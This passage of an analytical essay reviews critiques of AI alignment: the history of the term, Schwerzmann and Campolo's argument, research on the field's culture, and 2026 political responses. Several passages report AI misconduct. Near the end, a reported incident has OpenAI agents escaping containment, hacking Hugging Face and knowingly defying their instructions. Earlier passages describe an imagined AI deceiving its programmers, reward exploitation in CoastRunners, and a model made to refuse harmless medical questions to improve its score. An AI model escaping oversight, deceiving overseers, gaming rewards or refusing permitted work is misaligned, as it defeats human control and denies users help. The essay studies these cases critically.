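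*The Great Idolatry*, also written in opposition to the TESCREAL critics, uses their method against them. It groups more than twenty of their supposed traits, from "relational" to "localist", under the acronym "R9PRESENTATIONALism", and describes their beliefs as "just as quasi-religious as they accuse TESCREAL of being". It traces their hostility to talk of progress back to Catholic and Anglican polemics against Calvinism. On this account, the hostility then passed through Romantic reactionaries and twentieth-century literary movements to the environmental campaigners of the 1990s, who took it for a left-wing idea.

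Some readers took the acronym for satire, though its inventor was serious about the history. The genealogy is far weaker than the one it imitates, because Gebru and Torres can point to shared offices, mailing lists and grants within living memory, whereas this one spans four centuries and depends mainly on similar themes. It also misdescribes its targets, since Gebru builds technology herself and objects to particular systems. It is most useful as a warning that, with enough labels, a writer can give almost any opponent a religious ancestor. The critics' comparison of AGI with heaven and apocalypse is open to the same objection, because an expectation of catastrophe can resemble a religious one even when it comes from a calculation.

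### A study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, rather than its remote past. They call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a close description of a group's practices. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the team also asked people who work on alignment what they do each day and how they know they are making progress.

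Ahmed's research began in 2022 with the grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Ahmed found that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts. Money also drew in outsiders, including some computer science professors who, Ahmed told Hendrix, used the fund's grants to take a term off teaching and thought of them as ordinary research money. Other people said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

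This is better evidence about current alignment research than anything in Galton's papers, because it describes how a weak idea might spread today. If a forum's readers all learned the subject from the same books, they may all miss the same mistake. A funder's interests can have a similar effect. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a study of the field's donors, finds them unusually focused on technical problems at the expense of social ones.

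Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare AI safety with neighbouring fields, so their study cannot show that it is more insular than those fields. Their paper and *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed each other's work. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, explained to Hendrix that papers about power had been hard to publish elsewhere. AI safety researchers could give a similar reason for using their own forums.

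There is also some evidence that the community criticises itself. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the community had made and whether their favourite line of research could backfire. The interviewer also asked them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions, which suggests that insiders knew deference was a problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to remedy this with a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge the results.

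### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) tried to measure whether the field overlooks racism, a failing the paper attributes partly to the field's eugenic roots. Language models classified the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva had stated in advance what results would count against the argument, which few genealogists do.

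However, the definitions produced some of this result. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the instructions listed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper about a chatbot that discriminates against Black users would probably count as ethics, and its absence from the safety category would look like neglect. The classifiers also saw only titles and abstracts. The figures are good evidence that two groups of researchers divide up the subject, but they don't show whether eugenics, funding or conference habits caused the division.

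Silva's evidence about companies is more direct. Most AI developers' safety frameworks specify what level of dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, should trigger extra safeguards. Few have a trigger for racial discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, NVIDIA, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, which includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. A company can correct the omission by adding a trigger, regardless of which ideas influenced its founders in the 1990s.

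### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres's recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics either. Burrell defends it as ordinary engineering. If a hospital uses a system only to diagnose one disease, people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling what it does. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, the researchers knew which patients, images and outcomes mattered. Nobody could run a comparable trial of everything people might ask a chatbot. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for more specific goals because of what pursuing AGI does to research.

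A system with a defined task is easier to test, but it is not necessarily safe. Some of the best-documented racial harms that Silva lists came from narrow systems, including a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care and facial analysis systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women. Their narrow purpose helped researchers prove the harm, but the systems were already on the market by then. General systems have also done things that no narrow system was built to do, such as finding the algorithm for 3-SAT, so giving them up would mean forgoing such results.

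A hospital can take a middle course by restricting a general model to reading mammograms and testing it on that task as strictly as it would test any other machine. This would not help with an agent that has a wide range of tools and a vague instruction, because nobody can list in advance what it might do. Alignment researchers would say that companies are building such agents anyway and that somebody has to learn how to control them. Gebru and Torres suspect that this work makes the agents easier to sell. Both could be right, and a company could partly meet the objection by refusing to release an agent for any use it has not tested.

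## Alignment as an ethics of control

A company that refuses to release an untested agent still decides for itself what to test and what counts as a failure. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that talk of alignment hides such decisions and presents questions about power, and about how people want to live with AI, as the problem of keeping models under control. They base the argument on a close study of the word "alignment", which engineers and philosophers use in several senses.

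### From translation to chatbots

In machine translation, aligning two sentences means working out which words in one correspond to which words in the other. A group at IBM that included Fred Jelinek used the word this way around 1990, when the group began using statistics to translate between French and English. In "the black cat" and "le chat noir", for example, the second English word, "black", aligns with the third French word, "noir".

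In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio trained a neural network to align and translate at the same time. Before writing each new word, the network gives every word of the original a score *e* for how relevant it is, then turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = exp(eᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(eⱼ) over all the words).

Suppose the network is about to write "noir", and the scores are 0 for "the", 3 for "black" and 1 for "cat". The weights are then about 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11, so the network relies mostly on "black". Engineers call this attention, and it became the central part of the design of today's language models.

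Stuart Russell used the word differently in a 2014 white paper that Schwerzmann and Campolo quote, writing that an autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment". In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he explained that AI researchers, like statisticians and economists, had assumed that somebody else would supply the utility function. They could therefore make a machine better at maximising that function without making its decisions better for people. Both there and in *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that machines learn people's values from their behaviour. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee would learn that its owner sometimes wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

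It is not clear who first applied the word "alignment" to this problem. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion, someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. Another participant asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. The institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The institute left "value" out of the term so that people would not mistake learning values for the whole problem.

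*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term's later use. Paul Christiano was using it by 2016 but still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. By 2018 he had renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020. Schwerzmann and Campolo do not mention these changes, but the changes are good evidence for their argument because they show people using "alignment" for what they had previously called control.

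The term also spread beyond researchers. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, listed "value alignment" among its principles for AI. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers applied the idea to language models in their paper on InstructGPT. They called the objective of predicting the next token on a webpage "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

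Schwerzmann and Campolo suggest another source for the word, Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). Senge called a team aligned when its shared vision had become an extension of each member's own. Schwerzmann and Campolo think such language plays down the conflict between workers and owners, and that alignment in AI does something similar. They show that Senge used the word earlier, but not that anyone in AI took it from him. "Align" is an ordinary English verb, so Russell could have chosen it without reading about management or translation.

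### Four senses of alignment

Schwerzmann and Campolo find four senses of alignment in current work on language models. The first is matching sequences, as in the translation example. This sense hardly involves human values, and a bilingual reader can check whether the match is right.

They find a second sense in how people judge the outputs of a model that has learned only to predict text, and their example is hallucination. Researchers first complained that language models wrote bland text or got stuck in loops. Those working on summaries then found text that was "unfaithful" to the original document, and by 2020 they were calling it hallucination. Suppose a summary of an article about a factory closure correctly names the town's mayor, whom the article does not mention. An editor who wants a faithful summary will count this as a mistake, but a reader who wants to write to the mayor may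 be glad of it. In conversation, a model has to add information because the question usually doesn't contain the answer.

Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that people recognise such failures only afterwards, when an output disappoints them. This is often true, but some hallucinations are false whatever anyone expected, such as an invented court case cited in a legal brief.

The third sense is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to correct these failures. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers for InstructGPT, and selected them partly for their ability to notice sensitive content. The contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. Schwerzmann and Campolo think 40 people is very few for such an influential model.

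The contractors needed some idea of what a good answer was. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers had proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because these criteria were "simple and memorable". OpenAI replaced honesty with truthfulness, and DeepMind replaced it with correctness. A speaker can be honest and still say something false, as long as they believe it. Truthfulness requires the statement to be true, which contractors can check much more easily than whether a model believes it.

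Finally, alignment can mean preventing a superhuman AI from destroying humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a system whose goal was to make people smile. It might begin by pleasing them, then discover that drugs work better, and end by redesigning their brains while hiding this from its programmers. Writers who tell such stories often add a real case. OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points, and the program found a way to collect points that defeated the purpose of the race. This shows that a learning program can exploit a badly chosen score, but it doesn't show how a far more capable system would behave.

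Schwerzmann and Campolo object that this sense of alignment puts bare survival ahead of everything else people value. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophers postpone their traditional questions until they had dealt with the danger. That doesn't mean giving the questions up, and postponing them would be sensible in a short emergency. But nobody knows when this one would end, so the objection is fair.

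Schwerzmann and Campolo also distinguish the alignment of soldiers in a row, who take their positions from one another, from that of countries in the Cold War, which sided with one bloc or the other. They compare fine-tuning to the row of soldiers because people adjust to the model too. Developers choose values they can train into the model, and users learn which requests it will refuse. The comparison leaves out the officer who tells the soldiers where to stand. In fine-tuning, the company has that role, since it writes the contractors' instructions and decides when the model is ready.

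### One prompt and two kinds of norm

In the most useful part of the study, Schwerzmann and Campolo distinguish between "is" norms, which a model absorbs from patterns in text, and "ought" norms, which developers add.

If someone types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", a model that has learned only to predict text will continue with whatever usually follows such a sentence. It has learned grammar, for example that "can I" comes before "take" and not "takes". It may also have learned that people who post this question on a forum go on to describe their other symptoms, and that strangers reply that they take both all the time. Schwerzmann and Campolo call these patterns norms because the training text reflects the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote it and the choices of the engineers who selected it.

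The developers want something else. Their contractors write a good reply, which might explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and is risky with some tablets, and advise the person to ask a pharmacist. Contractors also compare other replies, and the developers train a reward model on their choices. With some invented figures, the result might be:

| Continuation | Before fine-tuning | Score | After fine-tuning |
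|---|---|---|---|
| More details, as on a forum | 50% | −1 | 9.4% |
| "Yes, I do it all the time" | 30% | 0 | 15.3% |
| A reply that explains the risk | 20% | 2 | 75.3% |

The last column, which assumes the usual penalty at strength 1, is each starting probability multiplied by exp(score), then rescaled so the column adds up to 100%.

The developers have made a careful reply more likely, but the careless one still appears about 15 times in 100. They have not given the model a rule that it must mention the risk. Schwerzmann and Campolo stress that both kinds of norm come from examples. They argue that even written principles, as in constitutional AI, work more like labels for sorting cases than like lines of a program.

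Developers can also add norms without meaning to. If the contractors prefer lists, the model will give its advice about ibuprofen in bullet points. Schwerzmann and Campolo mention the neutral-sounding list as one of the conventions that alignment makes seem natural. Users may take the list as a sign that the answer is balanced, though nobody chose it for that reason.

The distinction is less sharp than its names suggest. Forums are full of people telling each other what they ought to do, including to ask a pharmacist, so a model is trained on moral advice from the start. And the contractors' choices are themselves facts about what 40 people chose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) emphasises this second point. Following David Hume, it argues that facts about what people chose cannot establish what they ought to choose, however many choices are collected.

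The logic is right, but developers do not have to derive the "ought" from the data. They can adopt a premise, such as that an assistant should answer medical questions as a careful pharmacist would, and use data to learn how such a pharmacist would answer. Other people can then dispute the premise. Separating "is" from "ought" helps them find it, because they know to look in the contractors' instructions as well as in the training text.

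### The case against making control the problem

Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that alignment weakens people's ability to make ethical judgements and political decisions about AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment treats the control of behaviour as the main ethical problem.
2. To cover every use of a model, developers choose a few vague values, and they choose them in response to behaviour that has already gone wrong.
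3. They turn these values into scores, which become means of improving a model and stop being ends that a society might pursue.
4. This makes disputed choices look technical, removes them from public debate and hides who makes them.
5. So people become less able to judge and decide how to live with AI.

The history of the word supports the claim about control. Russell's *Human Compatible* has "the problem of control" in its subtitle. But he does not want developers to decide what is good and then enforce it. Replying to a similar criticism in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine. His essay for Edge describes a cautious machine that would talk with people at length, and explore their literature and history, before taking any serious action. This is still a form of control, but people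 would have to say what they wanted.

Schwerzmann and Campolo are also right that "helpful, honest and harmless" is vague. It may need to be, because a chatbot serves people who disagree about religion and politics, and a more detailed account of the good life would impose one group's view on the rest. They compare harmlessness with the principle in medical ethics that doctors should do no harm. That principle is equally vague, and it has not stopped doctors and the public from arguing about euthanasia. There is also nothing wrong with learning from failures, as aviation authorities do when they change the rules after a crash. The charge of vagueness is also slightly out of date, since Anthropic's written principles for Claude now cover details such as how to act in a situation that looks like a test.

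Scores do not always replace the value they measure. A hospital that counts infections still cares about its patients, and the count helps it to protect them. But managers may try to lower the count without preventing infections, perhaps by testing fewer people. Similarly, a developer might lower a model's score for harmful text by making the model refuse harmless questions about medicine. One could judge whether a company has started to treat harmlessness only as a means by looking at what it does when a model's score improves but the model gets worse for users.

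The claim about public debate matters most to the argument and has the least support. The 40 contractors worked for a company, and no public body approved their instructions, but the company would have had as much power without alignment. It would still have chosen the training text and decided whom to sell the model to, and users would have lived with whatever norms the text contained. To show that alignment removes decisions from public debate, Schwerzmann and Campolo would need a case in which people were debating an issue and stopped once a company called it technical.

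Developers can also involve the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the results. Fine-tuning can therefore incorporate public choices, but Anthropic remained free to ignore them. Schwerzmann and Campolo's complaint about who decides still applies, though more to companies than to the technique.

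The conclusion is an empirical claim about what people are able to do, but the study is theoretical and offers no data on it. The claim may be true of some people. An official who believes that researchers will soon solve alignment could well put off writing a law, but an official who believes that they cannot solve it might act sooner.

### Alignment and management

Schwerzmann and Campolo trace the word "alignment" to management only in passing, but *An introduction to the history of AI* puts management at the centre of its history. It argues that AI extends administrators' power over workers, citizens and land. Two articles in the collection it introduces give examples of this.

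Olessia Kirtchik places Soviet AI at the point where controlling machines becomes managing societies. The official Soviet philosophy, dialectical materialism, ruled out strong claims that a machine could equal the human mind, so researchers spoke of "tools to think with" and studied how people and machines could work together. From the 1970s, the researcher Dmitry Pospelov redefined AI as a kind of control system for problems too complex and poorly defined for ordinary mathematics, including problems of running an economy.

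Some AI researchers said that management was their subject, which is strong evidence that they saw it that way. Their work also complicates the story, because Pospelov's colleagues wanted to help planners manage but did not think anyone could reduce a planner's judgement to formulas. Managers who share that view may have less reason to hand over decisions.

Alexa Hagerty, Florencia Aranda and Diego Jemio study the Argentine province of Salta, whose government worked with Microsoft in the mid-2010s on a system to predict teenage pregnancies. In 2018 the governor said on television that the system could identify, five or six years ahead, a girl who was 86% "predestined" to become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the data used to test the system were nearly the same as the data used to train it, so its accuracy figures meant little. Hagerty and colleagues connect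 the project to a concern with underpopulation dating from the nineteenth century, when Argentine officials began to treat births as something for the state to manage.

A better test would have shown whether the predictions were accurate, but not what the province should do with them. Argentina's Congress was debating whether to legalise abortion that same year, and people also disagreed about sex education and contraception. A list of girls' names and addresses doesn't resolve these disagreements, and it makes it easier to treat pregnancy as a fault in particular families. The Salta system therefore shows how a technical system can draw attention away from a political question better than any example in Schwerzmann and Campolo's study does, although it was built for prediction and didn't require the idea of alignment.

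Management theory has a documented link to alignment, though a narrower one than a history of five centuries. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed how a company's owners can keep its managers from pursuing their own interests. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI, comparing a badly specified reward to a contract that does not cover every situation. If an owner pays a bonus for each sale, the manager may sell at a loss, much as Wiener's factory fills its warehouse with bottles.

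The theory applies differently to language models than to managers. A manager has interests that may conflict with the owner's, so calling the two "aligned" can hide a dispute about pay or working hours. A language model may have no such interests, but the people it affects do. If a call centre instructs its assistant to end conversations quickly, the owner saves money, but customers get less help and staff have to deal with those who ring back angry. A developer who calls the assistant "helpful" should be able to say which of these groups it helps.

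### Whether anyone is in control

A related criticism concerns the idea that AI is getting out of control. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and described an "out-of-control race" to build them. Critics who draw on Karl Marx and Langdon Winner see three mistakes in this picture. First, people attribute a will to machines they do not understand, as many did with home computers in the 1980s. Second, they think nobody is directing the technology because they cannot see who is, whereas Winner wrote that "behind modernization are always the modernizers". Third, they expect better algorithms and ethical principles to solve a political problem.

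The critics are right that people steer the development of AI. Governments publish national strategies, pay for research and restrict the export of chips, and companies choose how fast to work. Citizens can sometimes get such decisions reversed. In 2022 San Francisco allowed its police to use robots that could kill, then reversed the decision within days after protests.

The other parts of the criticism are weaker. A system can pursue the wrong goal without having a will, as Wiener's factory does. The critics also use "control" to mean both deciding to build a system and determining what it does afterwards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had the first kind of control but not the second. During a safety exercise that OpenAI had chosen to run, more than a thousand of its agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a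 company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI had not chosen the attack, and the agents acknowledged in messages to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

Even the decision to build may not be fully under one company's control. Each laboratory can stop its own work, but one that stops alone may only lose customers to the others. This is a reason for governments to act. The letter called for them to do so if the laboratories refused to pause, so it did not treat the problem as purely technical.

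Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) makes a better version of the political criticism. He argues that the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily, and that this danger would remain even if no machine ever went rogue. Some alignment work may increase the danger by speeding up progress towards such capabilities. On this view, alignment in the narrow sense would do nothing to prevent the disaster of a dictator controlling an obedient system. The argument does not depend on where the word "alignment" came from or on anyone mistaking machines for people.

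### How an ethics reaches a machine

Engineers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that any ethics for machines needs a technical form. Suppose a parliament voted that chatbots giving medical advice should always mention serious risks. Someone would still have to write examples, train the model on them and test whether it mentioned the risks of ibuprofen. If the developers refused because scores are a poor substitute for values, the model would keep producing the kind of answers people tend to write on forums.

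The reply shows that fine-tuning does not in itself avoid politics, since a democracy would need it too. Schwerzmann and Campolo partly agree, because they reject the view that alignment is pure ideology. Russell predicted that the search for human values would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector". That prediction partly came true when AI companies hired philosophers such as Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at DeepMind.

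However, hiring philosophers does not settle who should have authority. The parliament in the example could dismiss a minister who ignored its vote, but a company's customers can do little more than switch to another company, and its philosophers answer to the company itself. Engineers need somebody to tell them what to build, but the technical reply gives no reason why that should be their employer.

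### The bill and the lawsuit

Fear of misaligned AI has also led people to demand political control of it, which complicates the claim that such fear displaces politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the act would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

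*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would count if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Neither definition exempts aligned systems. The bill is therefore based on the same fear as much alignment research but reaches a different conclusion, that companies should not build these systems at all.

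The announcement also connects the fear of machines to the question of who owns them. It says the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", and it cites the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders had already made this connection in March. The first finding in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft from his office, is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. On that basis, it would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Schwerzmann and Campolo complain that alignment sidesteps the question of who has the energy and data to train models, but the draft uses a warning about catastrophe as a reason to restrict both data centres and the electricity they use.

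On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They also cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings may have been meant to make the companies look like responsible guardians, but the plaintiffs are using them to argue for a halt.

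The bill and the lawsuit refute the strong claim that people who see AI as a problem of control cannot also treat it as a political one. They are much weaker evidence that the fear has made politics better, or that it will change what companies do. The bill has not become law. Axios found it unclear how much support the bill would get, and thought it might matter mainly as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for tougher policies. By November Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). A lawsuit shows what the plaintiffs want, but a judge may reject it, and most citizens have no say in the result.

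These cases also do not show that alignment research prompted the action. Sanders and Casar were responding partly to an attack by real agents, and might have done so even if nobody had ever used the word "alignment". Schwerzmann and Campolo could also make a more modest claim, that fear of losing control determines which political questions get attention. A ban on superintelligence would not settle how today's chatbots should answer questions about abortion, or whether a call centre may replace its staff with one. Researchers could test the modest claim by counting how often legislators raised such questions before and after they began to worry about losing control of AI.
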